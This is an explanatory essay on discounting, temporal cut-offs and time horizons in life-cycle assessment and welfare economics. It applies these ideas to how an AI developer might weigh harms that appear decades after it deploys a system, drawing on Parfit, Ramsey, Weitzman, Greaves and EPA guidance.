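# Discounting in life-cycle assessment and the value of AI harms that appear decades after deployment

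## Discounting, cut-offs and life-cycle assessment explained

Discounting is the practice of giving a cost or a benefit less weight the later it arrives. Governments discount when they judge whether a pollution rule is worth its price, companies discount when they choose between investments, and some analysts do so in life-cycle assessment (LCA), a method that adds up a product's environmental effects from raw materials to disposal. Companies that build artificial intelligence face the same problem. Suppose a developer can pay now to prevent a harm that may appear 40 years after it releases a system. How much should it pay? That depends on the size of the harm and on its probability, and also on how much weight the harm loses by lying 40 years off. (Forty years is the far end of "a few decades", which means roughly 20 to 40 years throughout.)

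### Present value

Economists compare sums at different dates by converting each into its present value, which is what a later cost or benefit is worth today after discounting. The reasoning runs backwards from a savings account. Hellweg, Hofstetter and Hungerbühler (2003), in *Discounting and the Environment*, give the example of a euro invested at 5% a year, which grows to 11.47 euros in 50 years. Anyone who owes 100 euros in 50 years therefore needs to put aside only 8.72 euros now. In general, a harm of size H that occurs t years from now has, at a yearly discount rate r, the present value

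PV = H / (1 + r)^t

For a harm spread over many years, the analyst discounts each year's share separately and adds up the results. The rate is normally a real one, meaning that it leaves inflation out. For a single harm of 100 units, the formula gives:

| Yearly discount rate | Harm after 30 years | Harm after 50 years | Harm after 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 55 | 37 | 14 |
| 7% | 13 | 3.4 | 0.12 |

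Discounting at 2% halves the weight of a harm for every 35 years of delay, and discounting at 7% halves it about every ten. Because the reduction compounds, the ratio between the two weights grows with the delay. The weight at 2% is four times the weight at 7% after 30 years and about 120 times after 100. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Guidelines for Preparing Economic Analyses* (EPA, 2024) illustrates the effect of the rate with a $5 billion benefit that arrives in 30 years, which is worth $3.71 billion today at 1% and $287 million at 10%.

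Both rates in the table are realistic. The White House budget office made 2% the default for US regulatory analysis in November 2023, then withdrew that guidance in February 2025 and returned to its 2003 version (Febrizio, Hay and Xie, 2025, *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*). Hellweg and colleagues give 7% as the top of the typical range in European financial markets, and add that many companies use more than 10%. The rates differ partly because they reflect different points of view. EPA distinguishes social discounting, from the point of view of society as a whole, from private discounting, from the point of view of a particular person or firm. Economists often derive the social rate from the Ramsey rule, which combines pure time preference (giving a harm less weight only because it happens later) with an allowance for future people being richer.

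So the developer's question has no single answer yet. A safeguard that is certain to prevent a harm of 100 units in 40 years is worth up to 45 units today at a discount rate of 2%, a little under 7 at 7%, and about 2 at 10%. A developer that discounts like an ordinary company could reject a safeguard that a government discounting on society's behalf would buy at twenty times the price.

Small rates can also change a choice between two options. *Toward a Time-Aware Assessment Framework for the Carbon Cost of AI-Enabled Decarbonization* (Xu, Akinci and McComb, 2026) compares AI tools for construction and buildings over ten years, weighing the emissions each tool causes against those it avoids. One tool controls heating and cooling and saves 7.5 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year from the first year. Another predicts equipment faults and saves 12.5 tonnes a year, but only from the fifth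 year. Each saves 75 tonnes over the decade. After each system's own emissions are subtracted, the fault predictor has the slightly larger undiscounted saving, at 67 tonnes compared with 65. At a 3% discount rate, the heating controller has the larger saving, at 54.7 tonnes compared with 52.6. The order reverses at a rate of only 1.34%. The cases are deliberately stylised and the two totals are close, so the reversal is easy to produce. However, discounting has a larger effect over longer periods, and even a 1.34% rate removes about two-fifths of the weight of a harm 40 years away.

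### Temporal cut-offs

A temporal cut-off is a date after which the analyst leaves out all effects. Hellweg and colleagues describe it as a special case of discounting, with a rate of zero up to the date and an infinite rate after it. With a cut-off at 100 years, a harm of 100 units counts as 100 in year 99 and as nothing in year 101. Ordinary discounting at 2% would give 14.1 and 13.5, which is a more believable difference for two years. Compared with discounting at 2%, the cut-off gives more weight to harms before year 100 and none to harms after it. A harm of 100 units in year 60, for example, counts as 100 under the cut-off and 30 at 2%.

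Lueddeckens, Saling and Guenther (2021), in *Discounting and life cycle assessment*, do not accept that a cut-off is a kind of discounting. They treat the time horizon, the length of time over which effects count, as a boundary of the study, much like the choice of which factories to include. An analyst can set it by fairly objective criteria, such as how long an impact lasts or the date of a political target. A discount rate, in their view, expresses a particular decision-maker's preferences over time, which nobody can standardise. They would keep discounting out of product footprints and labels, where it could understate the damage that later generations inherit, and use it for choosing between alternatives.

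This is a fair point about where the two numbers come from, but it does not change the arithmetic. A harm beyond the boundary has zero weight in the total, whatever the analyst's reason for drawing the boundary there, and a reader who bases a decision on the total will treat that harm as if it did not matter.

Sometimes the discount rate determines the time horizon. EPA generally recommends that an analysis run long enough to capture all of a policy's effects, but it lets analysts stop once the discounted value of everything later is negligible. If "negligible" means less than 1% of the original value, a single harm reaches that point after 68 years at a 7% discount rate, after 233 years at 2%, and never at 0%. Someone who stops at 70 years because "nothing after that matters much" has therefore picked a high discount rate, perhaps without noticing. EPA also advises analysts to account for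 late costs or benefits that are large relative to the total, even if their net value is negligible.

### The stages of a life-cycle assessment

Analysts have argued about cut-offs most persistently in LCA, which often has to set emissions today against emissions from a landfill centuries later. The rules for the method come from the International Organization for Standardization, in ISO's *Environmental management* (2006), which ISO confirmed in 2022 and which the American Society for Quality republished unchanged as ASQ's *Environmental management* (2014). A full study has four stages, and Fernandez, Na and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of ML Resource Utilization Requires Model Life Cycle Assessment*, explain them with a machine-learning model as the product:

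- **Goal and scope.** The analyst decides what to measure, per what unit of service (say, one batch of queries that the model answers), and which processes fall inside the study.
- **Inventory.** The analyst lists what goes in and what comes out, such as electricity, water, minerals and emissions, for the hardware as well as for training and use.
- **Impact assessment.** Standard conversion factors turn the inventory into effects, for example a contribution to global warming or to ill health.
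- **Interpretation.** The analyst checks how complete and how sensitive the results are, looks for the stage that contributes most, and draws conclusions.

The French developer Mistral AI has carried out such a study on its model Mistral Large 2. *Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI* (2025) puts the model's footprint after training and 18 months of use at 20,400 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent and 281,000 cubic metres of water, and also reports mineral depletion. The study measured warming over 100 years, a standard choice that introduces a temporal cut-off into the impact assessment, because the total excludes any warming the gases cause after their first century.

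None of these three categories would register a person whom an AI system wrongly refused a loan. According to the standard, an LCA typically leaves out economic and social aspects, although analysts may extend the approach to them. The boundary can also exclude many environmental impacts. *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026) covers a French model that anyone may download and modify, but the analysis stops at the validation of the finished model. The stated reason is that unknown third parties can reuse the model in ways that no single assessment can follow. An existing LCA of an AI model is therefore little help in estimating what the system may do to people in 40 years. A developer might still borrow the way LCA practitioners handle time, since they have to state where the count stops and, if they discount, at what rate.

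### Latency, persistence and late discovery

An analyst can discount a harm only after giving it a date, and "a harm that appears decades later" may describe quite different situations.

**Latency** is the time between exposure to a hazard and the harm it causes. The US National Cancer Institute's dictionary entry *latency period* mentions radiation and viruses as typical exposures. A person who breathes in asbestos fibres may feel nothing for decades and then fall ill. By then the exposure may be long over, and removing the source cannot undo it.

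**Persistence** is how long a hazard stays in place and able to cause harm. Hellweg and colleagues point to chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases that damage the ozone layer. Governments have restricted them, but older building materials still contain them and will keep releasing them for a long time. A late clean-up does help here, because removing the material in year 30 prevents leaks from year 31 onwards. Radioactive waste is the extreme case of persistence. Asbestos has both persistence and latency, because the fibres can sit in a wall for decades before someone drills into it and the latency period begins.

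With **late discovery**, the harm happens early but is discovered late, as when a tumour grows for years before a scan finds it. The word "latency" can be confusing because it has two senses. *Latent period*, an entry from the International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry (IUPAC), defines it as either the delay from exposure to illness or the period from the start of a disease to its detection.

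The present value of a harm depends on whether the analyst dates it to when it occurred or when it was discovered. Suppose a lending model wrongly turns down applicants from its first year, causing 10 units of harm a year, until an auditor notices after ten years. If the analyst enters all 100 units at the date of discovery, their present value at a 7% discount rate is 51. If the analyst enters them in the years when the applicants went without loans, it is 70. EPA's guidance supports the second method, because it ties value to the change in people's welfare and to the date of that change. Its example is arsenic in drinking water. When a regulator cuts exposure, cancer cases fall only gradually to their new level, so the benefit belongs in the years when fewer people fall ill, not in the year of the rule.

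### Does it matter, can anyone foresee it, and who pays?

People who say that developers should ignore harm in 40 years may mean that it matters less, that nobody can predict or prevent it, or that somebody else will pay for it. Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the others.

Hellweg and colleagues find wide agreement among ethicists that all generations deserve equal treatment, and they conclude that LCA should not discount harm to future generations merely because it occurs later (pure time preference). They acknowledge that most living people do favour the near future over the distant future. Accepting equal treatment does not settle the discount rate, however, because one can believe that a death in 2066 is exactly as bad as a death today and still discount money, since money invested today grows.

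EPA tells analysts to keep uncertainty about future costs and benefits out of the discount rate. Suppose the harm of 100 units in 40 years has a 10% chance of occurring. The expected harm is 10 units, and its present value at 2% is 4.5. An analyst could also reach 4.5 by treating the harm as certain and raising the rate to about 8%. But that rate would then treat a harm in 80 years as if its chance were 1%, and a harm in 120 years as if it were 0.1%, without evidence for either figure. Some hazards become more likely with time. Hellweg and colleagues similarly object that a constant discount rate represents uncertainty with an exponential curve that damage seldom follows. They prefer to model the possible futures as separate scenarios.

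Whether prevention can wait depends on the hazard. Hellweg and colleagues imagine a landfill that releases almost nothing for 200 years. Someone could extract its heavy metals either today or at the end of that period, for 1 million euros either way. At a return of 2.3% a year, 11,000 euros invested now would cover the later extraction. The calculation works because the metals stay in place and remain removable. It would fail for a hazard with a long latency, where acting is useful only before the exposure. It also assumes that the fund survives for two centuries and that someone then spends it on the landfill. Lueddeckens and colleagues report that Hellweg and colleagues did not think one could count on this.

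Who will pay for a harm depends on institutions. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) counts "future resource users" among those who bear the environmental costs of AI, and notes that AI's share of the wider damage is hard to trace. A developer that expects never to pay for a harm can record its cost as zero in its own accounts, even if it agrees that the harm is grave and fairly likely. Lowering the discount rate does not change this, because a cost of zero has a present value of zero at any rate.

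## Arguments for and against giving later harm less weight

Two people who discount later harm at different rates may disagree about ethics, economic growth, or both. The Ramsey rule helps separate these disagreements. In *Discounting for climate change*, Greaves derives the rule from a simple account of what a society might want to achieve.

### The Ramsey rule

Imagine a planner who wants the total well-being of all people, now and later, to be as high as possible. The planner's goal is to maximise

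V = ∫ Δ(t) × N(t) × u(c(t)) dt

where N(t) is the number of people alive at time t, c(t) is what each of them consumes, u converts consumption into well-being, and Δ(t) is the weight the planner gives to well-being at that time. "Consumption" is meant broadly and includes clean air and safety as well as groceries. The model also assumes that everyone alive at the same moment consumes the same amount, which causes trouble later.

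Now suppose the people at time t receive one extra unit of consumption. Total value rises by Δ(t) × u′(c(t)), where u′ is the well-being that an extra unit brings. This product can shrink over time for two reasons. The weight Δ may fall, and the yearly rate at which it falls, δ, is pure time preference. Also, an extra unit does less for people as they get richer. If consumption grows at a yearly rate g, and each 1% of extra consumption makes a further unit worth η% less, then u′ falls at ηg a year. When two quantities shrink at steady rates, their product shrinks at the sum of the rates, so the discount rate is

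r = δ + ηg

Economists who accept the formula can reach very different discount rates. In his review of climate change for the British government, Nicholas Stern set δ at 0.1%, η at 1 and growth at 1.3%, which gives a discount rate of 1.4%. The economist Martin Weitzman suggested 2% for δ, 2 for η and 2% for growth, which gives 6%. A harm of 100 units in 40 years is worth 57 units today at Stern's rate and 10 at Weitzman's.

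Of the three inputs, η is the hardest to picture. If η is 1, an extra pound does half as much good for someone who is twice as rich, and if η is 2, it does a quarter as much. Greaves describes a thought experiment by the economist Anthony Atkinson that lets people find their own value. Someone takes money from a person on £50,000 and carries it in a leaky bucket to a person on £20,000, and people decide how much can leak out before the transfer stops being worthwhile. Anyone who would accept a loss of at most 60% has an η of 1, and anyone who would accept at most 80% has an η of about 1.75. In the standard model, η also measures the planner's aversion to risk and to inequality among people alive at the same time. A higher η gives less weight to descendants who are richer than the people paying, and more weight to descendants who are poorer.

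Economic growth is a reason to discount future money and goods, because richer people benefit less from additional amounts of them, whereas pure time preference discounts well-being itself. Broome (1994) argues in *Discounting the future* that supporters and opponents of discounting disagree less than they seem to, because they often have different goods in mind.

### Pure time preference

Frank Ramsey, the Cambridge philosopher and mathematician behind the rule, rejected pure time preference. In *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928), he called the practice "ethically indefensible" and attributed it to "the weakness of the imagination", although he also worked out what would follow from it.

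In *Energy Policy and the Further Future*, Parfit argues that lateness alone is no reason to give a harm less weight. At a discount rate of 5% a year, one death next year counts as much as about 285 million deaths 400 years from now. (Parfit's own figure is a billion, but that takes about 425 years.) He accepts that a later harm often deserves less attention because it may be less likely, its victims may be richer, or compensating them may be cheap to arrange. But these are separate reasons, and each applies only where the facts support it. Distance in space also goes along with many morally relevant facts, yet nobody proposes discounting harm by a fixed percentage per yard.

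Another objection, which Broome raises in several works, is that discounting can make a planner's judgments inconsistent over time. Suppose a planner in 2026, with δ at 2%, can prevent either 10 injuries in 2040 or 15 equally bad injuries in 2066. The planner prevents the 10, because 26 more years of discounting reduce the 15 to about 9. In 2066 the planner sees no reason to count an injury for less because it is more recent, and wishes they had prevented the 15. The planner has learned nothing new and could have foreseen this regret. Applying the discount to past years as well would remove the inconsistency, but it would imply that a death in 1926 was worse than an identical death today, which is hard to believe. Greaves adds that foreseeable regret is arguably less serious than making a plan that one knows one will try to reverse.

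One defence of pure time preference appeals to special ties. Parents are entitled to care more about their children than about strangers, and somewhat less about their great-grandchildren, so perhaps a generation is entitled to care less about each generation that follows. Parfit replies that such a discount must level off, since it would be odd to care less about the sixteenth generation than about the fifteenth. He also denies that special ties justify discounting grave harm. For example, a government that expects fallout from a nuclear test to kill several of its citizens would be wrong to move the test to the Indian Ocean so that foreigners die instead.

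Mogensen's *‘The only ethical argument for positive 𝛿’?* argues that both replies are weaker than they look. Special ties seem to matter when people inflict harm, since it is worse to steer a runaway trolley towards one's own child than towards a stranger. Mogensen grants that the discount rate has to fall towards zero, but sees nothing irrational in a society changing its preferences as its members change. He also acknowledges that his argument has limits. At a discount rate of 1.5% a year, one person alive now would count for as much as 1,710 descendants in 500 years. Since descendants should not count for less than strangers, one of us would also have to count for as much as 1,710 strangers alive today. Mogensen finds this degree of partiality excessive. Kinship also gives people no reason to discount harm to other people's descendants.

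He argues that these limits mostly disappear when humanity decides as a whole, as it might on climate change, because the next generation consists entirely of the children of people now living. The argument is not much help to a single company or country whose products will harm other people's grandchildren. Over 40 years, it would not justify much of a discount anyway, because most of the victims would be people already alive and their children.

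Another defence of discounting is that, without it, people would have to save too much. Ramsey calculated that a family with £500 a year ought to save about £300, and admitted that this was far more than anyone would normally suggest. Kenneth Arrow found that, on plausible assumptions, a zero δ would require people to save over two-thirds of their income, though a higher η or faster technical progress would lower that figure. Parfit replies that any limit on sacrifice should be stated directly instead of being built into a discount rate. Suppose the same payment could prevent either a small catastrophe soon or a large one later. The sacrifice is the same either way, so the worry about excessive demands gives no reason to prefer one option, yet a discount rate could still favour preventing the small catastrophe.

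Two mathematical results, by Tjalling Koopmans in 1960 and Peter Diamond in 1965, are harder to dismiss. If everybody enjoys 1 unit of well-being a year in one endless future and 2 units in another, both totals are infinite, so adding up cannot show which future is better. No complete ranking of endless futures can treat all generations alike, prefer every change that benefits somebody and harms nobody, and also be continuous, meaning that tiny changes in well-being never make the ranking jump. A positive δ gives up equal treatment and makes the totals finite. Some economists have taken this as a reason to discount. *Should We Discount the Welfare of Future Generations?*, by Chichilnisky, Hammond and Stern, still set Ramsey against Koopmans and Arrow in 2018.

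Greaves reports several ways to avoid the conclusion that δ must be positive. One can give up continuity, as Lars-Gunnar Svensson did in 1980, or point out that humanity will not last forever. Partha Dasgupta's reply, which seems decisive in practice, is that any positive δ satisfies the theorems, however small. A rate of 10^-100 per cent would leave a harm in a million years with practically all its weight. The theorems therefore give no support to a δ of 1 or 2 per cent.

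Finally, some economists defend discounting on democratic grounds. They argue that if voters care less about the distant future, a government that ignores their preference is being paternalistic. Parfit answers that even if a government should do what the majority wants, the majority may still be wrong. A government may also have a duty to people who cannot vote yet, as the economist Arthur Pigou believed. Moreover, evidence that people discount their own later pleasures does not show that they are entitled to discount other people's.

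### Growth, investment and the missing fund

The growth term ηg is less controversial. Few would object to taking wealth into account if a million pounds of damage will fall on people twice as rich as those who could prevent it. But g describes average consumption, and the victims may not be average. Greaves notes that rich people alive today would pay for most climate policy and that the poorest people, present and future, would gain most. The beneficiaries may be only slightly richer than the people paying, or poorer, so the growth term could be close to zero or negative.

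Economists also appeal to opportunity cost. Suppose a safeguard yields benefits equivalent to a return of 2% a year, while other investments yield 5%. Buying the safeguard would leave later generations poorer than putting the same money into the other investments. This is a good argument if the money would actually go into those investments. As Greaves explains, a planner can use the return on capital to judge whether some other investment would do better. The planner can use the Ramsey rule to judge whether the project is better than consuming the money now. A safeguard can fail the first test and pass the second, in which case it is still worth buying if nobody is going to make the better investment.

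Parfit illustrates the moral argument against discounting with a policy that may cause genetic deformities. If a government intends to pay each victim a fixed sum, it can set aside much less for a child born in 20 years than for one born next year, so the later deformity is cheaper to compensate but no less bad. If the government will not pay, perhaps because it could never tell which deformities its policy had caused, the lower cost of compensation is irrelevant, yet applying a discount rate would still give the later deformity less weight.

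Ramsey knew that his theory depended on savings surviving. He assumed that no later generation would "selfishly" consume them, and he warned that wars and earthquakes could destroy the principal as well as the interest. Sunstein and Rowell (2007), in *On Discounting Regulatory Benefits*, defend discounting but doubt that anyone will invest the resources for future generations. Part of the problem is that cost-benefit analysis usually tests only whether those who gain could compensate those who lose, without requiring them to do so.

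One reply is that a richer economy will compensate later generations, so nobody needs a separate fund. Hellweg and colleagues note that this assumes the economy will grow despite environmental damage. Even if it does, a person who falls ill may gain no more from that growth than anyone else. A company that skips a safeguard and pays out the savings as dividends benefits its shareholders, who may have no connection to the eventual victims.

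### The rising value of avoided harm

The growth term has a further problem when the harm is injury or illness. A broken leg presumably hurts a rich person about as much as a poor one, but an extra pound does less for the rich person, so compensating them takes more pounds. Under the Ramsey rule, the value of an extra pound falls at ηg a year, so the compensation for the same injury rises at ηg a year. Discounting that rising sum at δ + ηg cancels the growth terms and leaves only δ. If δ is zero, an injury in 40 years counts as much as the same injury today.

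This holds exactly only if the injury does as much harm to richer people and its money value rises as fast as η implies. In practice the value may rise faster or more slowly. It is a mistake to treat the sum that people would pay today as fixed and then discount it as though it were money going to richer people. Greaves makes the same point about the environment. If future people have more gadgets and less clean air, an improvement in air quality may be worth more to them than to us, even though they are richer overall.

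Hellweg and colleagues give an example in which the overall discount rate is negative. They set δ at zero, η at 2, and both economic growth and the return on investment at 2.3%. The compensation people demand for an environmental harm then grows at 4.6% a year, while the money set aside to pay it grows at only 2.3%, so the overall rate is about −2.3%. After 40 years, compensation of 100 euros has risen to 604 euros, but 100 euros set aside has grown to only 248. Someone who wants to pay in full must set aside 243 euros now, more than twice what the harm would cost if it happened today.

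The result depends on the fund growing more slowly than the demand. If the fund also earned 4.6%, the overall rate would be zero, and the authors think a rate close to zero is likely. They also allow that very rich people might refuse any sum for some losses, in which case no fund would be large enough. The legal scholar Trachtenberg similarly argues against discounting lives, on the grounds that health care costs rise faster than other prices and that lives in rich countries improve over time.

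The arguments against discounting do not apply to every harm. If a company loses £1 million in 2066, the ordinary case for discounting money still applies. A developer with a safeguard against harm in 40 years would therefore need to know whether it is preventing lost revenue or lost health before choosing a discount rate.

### Why not wait?

Emmett Keeler and Shan Cretin argued in 1983 against discounting costs but not lives, because a planner who does so will never start any life-saving programme. Suppose £1 million saves one life in any year and money earns 5% a year. After one year the planner has £1.05 million and can save 1.05 lives, and after 50 years the planner has £11.47 million and can save more than 11. If a life counts the same whenever it is saved, waiting longer always looks better, even after 50 years.

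The argument is valid on its assumptions, and it is a problem for anyone who would combine a 5% rate for costs, a zero rate for lives and a constant price per life saved. Sunstein and Rowell record two objections. Frank Ackerman and Lisa Heinzerling objected that the public would never accept so many deaths in the meantime, but Sunstein and Rowell answer that an unacceptable conclusion may still follow from the premises. Richard Revesz objected that environmental damage left alone can get worse or become irreversible. His objection is stronger because it challenges the assumption that the cost of saving a life stays at £1 million. If that cost rises by 5% a year, waiting saves no additional lives, and if it rises faster, waiting saves fewer.

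Postponing protection is also useless against a latent hazard such as asbestos once the exposure is over. The postponement argument is about when to spend a growing fund on protection, and it does not show that a death in 50 years is less bad than a death now.

### Living people and later generations

Harm delayed by 40 years may fall on someone alive today, such as a 20-year-old who is exposed to a carcinogen now and falls ill at 60, or on someone not yet born, such as a 30-year-old who falls ill in 2066. Revesz (1999), in *Environmental Regulation, Cost-Benefit Analysis, and the Discounting of Human Lives*, argues that regulators have wrongly treated these cases as one problem. Discounting latent harm to a living person compares different times in the same life, while discounting harm to later generations compares different people, so an argument for one may not apply to the other.

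When a harm is latent, regulators can ask the people at risk what they would pay to avoid it. People may well pay less to avoid cancer at 60 than to avoid cancer next year, partly because they will have had the years in between. Sunstein and Rowell suggest that regulators use what people would pay today to remove the later risk, with no further discount, because each person has already included one. Later generations can't be asked. Sunstein and Rowell would still discount the money that those generations will spend on safety, and would treat the duties owed to them as a separate question. In their view, refusing to discount is a poor way to meet those duties and may even hurt later generations. Critics are unhappy with this approach because it can justify very little spending now. If a life is worth $8 million, saving one 100 years from now justifies spending only $581 today at a 10% rate.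 That calculation doesn't settle the moral question of what is owed to later generations.

Viscusi (2007), in *Rational Discounting for Regulatory Analysis*, rejects a separate discount rate for later generations. He would count effects on them in full and then discount at the same rate as for everyone else. He thinks this is already generous, since self-interested voters might give their richer descendants no weight at all. At his example rate of 3%, a harm keeps 55% of its weight after 20 years, 5% after 100, and about one part in 7 trillion after 1,000, which he says "need not be a cause for alarm". Using one rate avoids an odd jump in value between people born just before and just after some date. But this argument for consistency doesn't favor 3% over 1%, since any single rate would avoid the jump.

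Heinzerling (2001), in *The Temporal Dimension in Environmental Law*, objects to discounting lives even within one generation. Analysts usually date the benefit of a rule to the year in which people would have fallen ill or died. She argues that the benefit begins when the risk falls, because the disease often starts long before anyone can detect it and is too late to prevent by the time it is diagnosed. People who know of their exposure also suffer from anxiety in the meantime, and communities quarrel over whether to move away. As with late discovery, the choice of date changes the result. At a 7% discount rate, a harm of 100 units is worth 18 if dated to a diagnosis in 25 years, and 100 if dated to an exposure today.

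She is surely right that prevention has to happen before the disease begins and that fear is a present harm. It is less clear that the whole value of the saved life should be counted in the year of exposure, because someone who dies at 60 has still had the healthy years before then. An analyst could count the fear now and the lost years when they occur. Her argument also barely applies when the exposure itself is far in the future, as with waste that leaks in 200 years.

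### Uncertain rates and declining rates

So far each rate has been a single number, but nobody knows how fast the economy will grow over a century, and philosophers have not settled δ either. In 1998 Weitzman showed that this uncertainty matters in a surprising way. Suppose the right rate is either 1% or 7% for all time, with equal probability. It is tempting to use the average, 4%. Weitzman averaged the present values instead. For a harm of 100 units, this gives:

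| Delay | Value at 1% | Value at 7% | Average value | Equivalent single rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 years | 74 | 13 | 44 | 2.8% |
| 100 years | 37 | 0.1 | 18.5 | 1.7% |
| 300 years | 5.1 | almost 0 | 2.5 | 1.2% |

The equivalent rate declines towards 1% because the 7% case soon contributes almost nothing to the average. After 100 years, practically all of the expected value comes from the 1% case. At a flat 4%, the harm in 100 years would be worth 2 units instead of 18.5, and the harm in 300 years would be worth less than a thousandth of a unit.

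In 2004 the economist Christian Gollier pointed out that the same numbers can give the opposite result. If the analyst averages what £1 will have grown to by the end of the period, the 7% case dominates. After 100 years, £1 becomes £2.70 at 1% and £868 at 7%, and the average of £435 corresponds to a rate of 6.3%. Neither average is obviously correct. To choose between them, the analyst has to ask how much a pound would add to people's well-being in each possible future. Greaves finds wide agreement in the later literature that something like Weitzman's conclusion is correct, although economists still disagree about the reasons and the exact conditions.

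The example assumes that the rate, whichever it turns out to be, stays the same forever. If the rate were instead 1% or 7% at random each year, high and low years would even out, and the equivalent rate would stay at about 3.9% however long the delay. A declining discount rate therefore requires persistent uncertainty, such as not knowing whether growth will be slow for the whole century. It also brings back the problem of consistency. Ramsey noticed in 1928 that if people used a high rate for the first 50 years and a lower one afterwards, they would compare the years 2000 and 2050 at the low rate. People alive in 2000 would make the same comparison at the high rate and might then undo the earlier plan.

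### The chance that society ends

People who set δ at zero often add a small amount for the chance that nobody will be alive to suffer the harm. Stern's 0.1% is a yearly probability of human extinction from causes other than climate change. Even Parfit could accept this addition, because it is a claim about facts and deaths that do not occur do not matter. At a constant 0.1% a year, humanity has a 96% chance of surviving 40 years, a 90% chance of surviving 100 and a 37% chance of surviving 1,000. The addition therefore barely reduces the weight of a harm in 40 years. Halving that weight would require a yearly extinction probability of about 1.7%.

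An analyst deciding how much to spend on preventing a catastrophe that could end society must not include the probability of that catastrophe in the discount rate. Doing so would count the hazard twice and perversely reduce the value of preventing it. Stern avoids this by leaving climate change out of his 0.1% rate.

Very unlikely disasters can also dominate the calculation. *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2009) proves a "dismal theorem" that, under certain conditions, the expected value of setting aside a little more for the future is infinite. As a simplified example, suppose η is 2, so each time people's consumption halves, an extra unit is worth four times as much to them. If each further halving is half as likely as the one before, each step adds twice as much to the expected value as the previous step, and the total grows without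 limit. If each further halving were only a tenth as likely as the one before, the steps would shrink and the total would be finite.

Weitzman argued that limited evidence about the climate leaves us with a "fat tail", meaning that the probability of disasters falls so slowly as their severity increases that the expected loss is infinite. Applying an ordinary discount rate leaves the loss infinite, because any positive fraction of infinity is still infinite. Assuming that consumption never falls below some minimum makes the expected loss finite, but its size then depends heavily on the chosen minimum, about which there is little evidence.

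William Nordhaus replied in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011) that Weitzman's theorem holds only under special conditions. The probability distribution must have a fat enough tail, and the value of an extra unit of consumption must rise without limit as people approach destitution. The second condition implies that society should give up almost everything to remove even a minuscule chance of total ruin, which no society does. Nordhaus also argued that people can learn that things are going badly and change course before the worst happens. He seems right that the infinite expected loss comes from the assumptions, but Weitzman's practical warning still holds. When a disaster could be extreme, its probability can matter far more than the choice between a 2% and a 4% discount rate, and the evidence for that probability may be very thin. The argument about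 learning is also weakest for hazards with long latency, because people discover the harm only after they have been exposed.

### Fading predictability

Someone can believe that people in the year 3000 matter as much as people alive today and still think we should ignore them. Perhaps nobody can foresee what would help them, and later events will wipe out the effects of whatever we do now. I think many people who dismiss the far future have this in mind, rather than pure time preference.

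In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Christian Tarsney models the worry that later events will cancel an action's long-term effects. (Longtermism is the view that effects on the very distant future should largely decide what we do now.) In his model, someone tries to move civilisation into a better state that would last, but each year there is some chance that an unrelated event cancels the difference, for instance because humanity dies out or reaches the better state anyway. If that chance is 2% a year, 45% of the expected effect remains after 40 years and less than 2% after 200. The arithmetic is almost the same as for a 2% discount rate, but this 2% is an estimate that evidence could correct.

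He concludes that if civilisation may become enormous and last for a very long time, trying to influence it can have a high expected value even though the effects fade. On some views of the world, however, most of that value comes from tiny probabilities of astronomical payoffs, which gives people who distrust such gambles a reason to distrust the result.

David Thorstad, who is more sceptical, argues in *The Scope of Longtermism* that for most decisions, the probability of large effects on the distant future falls faster than their size grows, and that the possible good and bad effects tend to cancel out. He allows exceptions, such as the search for asteroids that might hit the Earth, where astronomers can calculate orbits in advance and an impact is clearly worse than a miss.

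Work on "cluelessness" raises a related difficulty. Helping a stranger across the road delays a few drivers, which may change when they conceive their children and therefore which people ever exist. Greaves argues in *Cluelessness* (2016) that we can set such effects aside, because we have no more reason to expect them to be bad than good. She is more troubled by cases with evidence on both sides. For example, a health programme may change the size of the population, and there are serious arguments both that this would help later generations and that it would hurt them. We cannot reasonably assume that these effects cancel out, but no particular estimate seems reasonable either.

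These arguments are a better reason for neglecting the far future than pure time preference is, because they do not assume that later people matter less. They do not apply equally to every hazard, since some harms, as Parfit also observes, become more likely with time. A steel drum of long-lived toxic waste may well be intact in 10 years but will almost certainly have corroded in 1,000, so a steady yearly discount for uncertainty would give a leak less weight as it became more likely. Tarsney, in *Does a Discount Rate Measure the Costs of Climate Change?*, similarly concludes that over long periods a discount rate is at best a poor proxy for the considerations it is meant to represent.

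Cluelessness is also less of a problem when someone can identify the mechanism of a harm and the people exposed to it. Like any act, a safeguard against a known carcinogen will have unforeseeable side effects, but its main effect is not in doubt. Even if the expected size of a harm shrinks quite rapidly, a substantial part of it can remain after a few decades. A harm 40 years away would lose 99% of its expected size only if the chance of something cancelling it were about 11% every year.

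## How life-cycle assessments treat time, and what changes when the horizon moves

Most life-cycle assessments contain no discount rate. Analysts usually add up emissions from different years as though they all happened at once, so a gas that damages the ozone layer in 200 years counts the same as one that damages it today. But time still affects the result, because many standard conversion factors exclude effects after a particular date. Hellweg and colleagues call this implicit discounting, and a reader who sees only the final score may not know it has happened.

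### Warming over 20, 100 or 500 years

The best-known example is the global warming potential, which converts a kilogram of any greenhouse gas into the amount of carbon dioxide that would trap the same heat over a chosen period. Analysts typically choose 20, 100 or 500 years. Methane is a powerful greenhouse gas, but most of it breaks down within a few decades, whereas much of the carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries. A short period therefore makes methane look worse. Lueddeckens, Saling and Guenther (2020), in *Temporal issues in life cycle assessment*, give methane a potential of 72 over 20 years and 25 over 100 years. (Newer estimates are slightly higher and follow the same pattern.)

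Suppose one heating system leaks 1 kg of methane and another emits 40 kg of carbon dioxide. Over 20 years, the methane has the same warming effect as 72 kg of carbon dioxide, so the leaking system is worse. Over 100 years, it has the same effect as 25 kg, so the leaking system is better. Two analysts who agree on all the physical facts but use different time horizons would give a buyer opposite advice about which system is cleaner.

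The 100-year horizon became standard largely by elimination. In the early 1990s, researchers discussed whether to discount future warming, but the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate science, offered fixed periods instead. The ecologist Philip Fearnside thinks most people chose 100 years because the shortest option was obviously too short and the longest too long. He also gives a more principled defence. A 50-year-old decision-maker may care about everything that happens until their grandchildren die, which is about a century. This explains why a 50-year-old might lose interest after 100 years, but the carbon dioxide will still be warming the planet for people alive after that.

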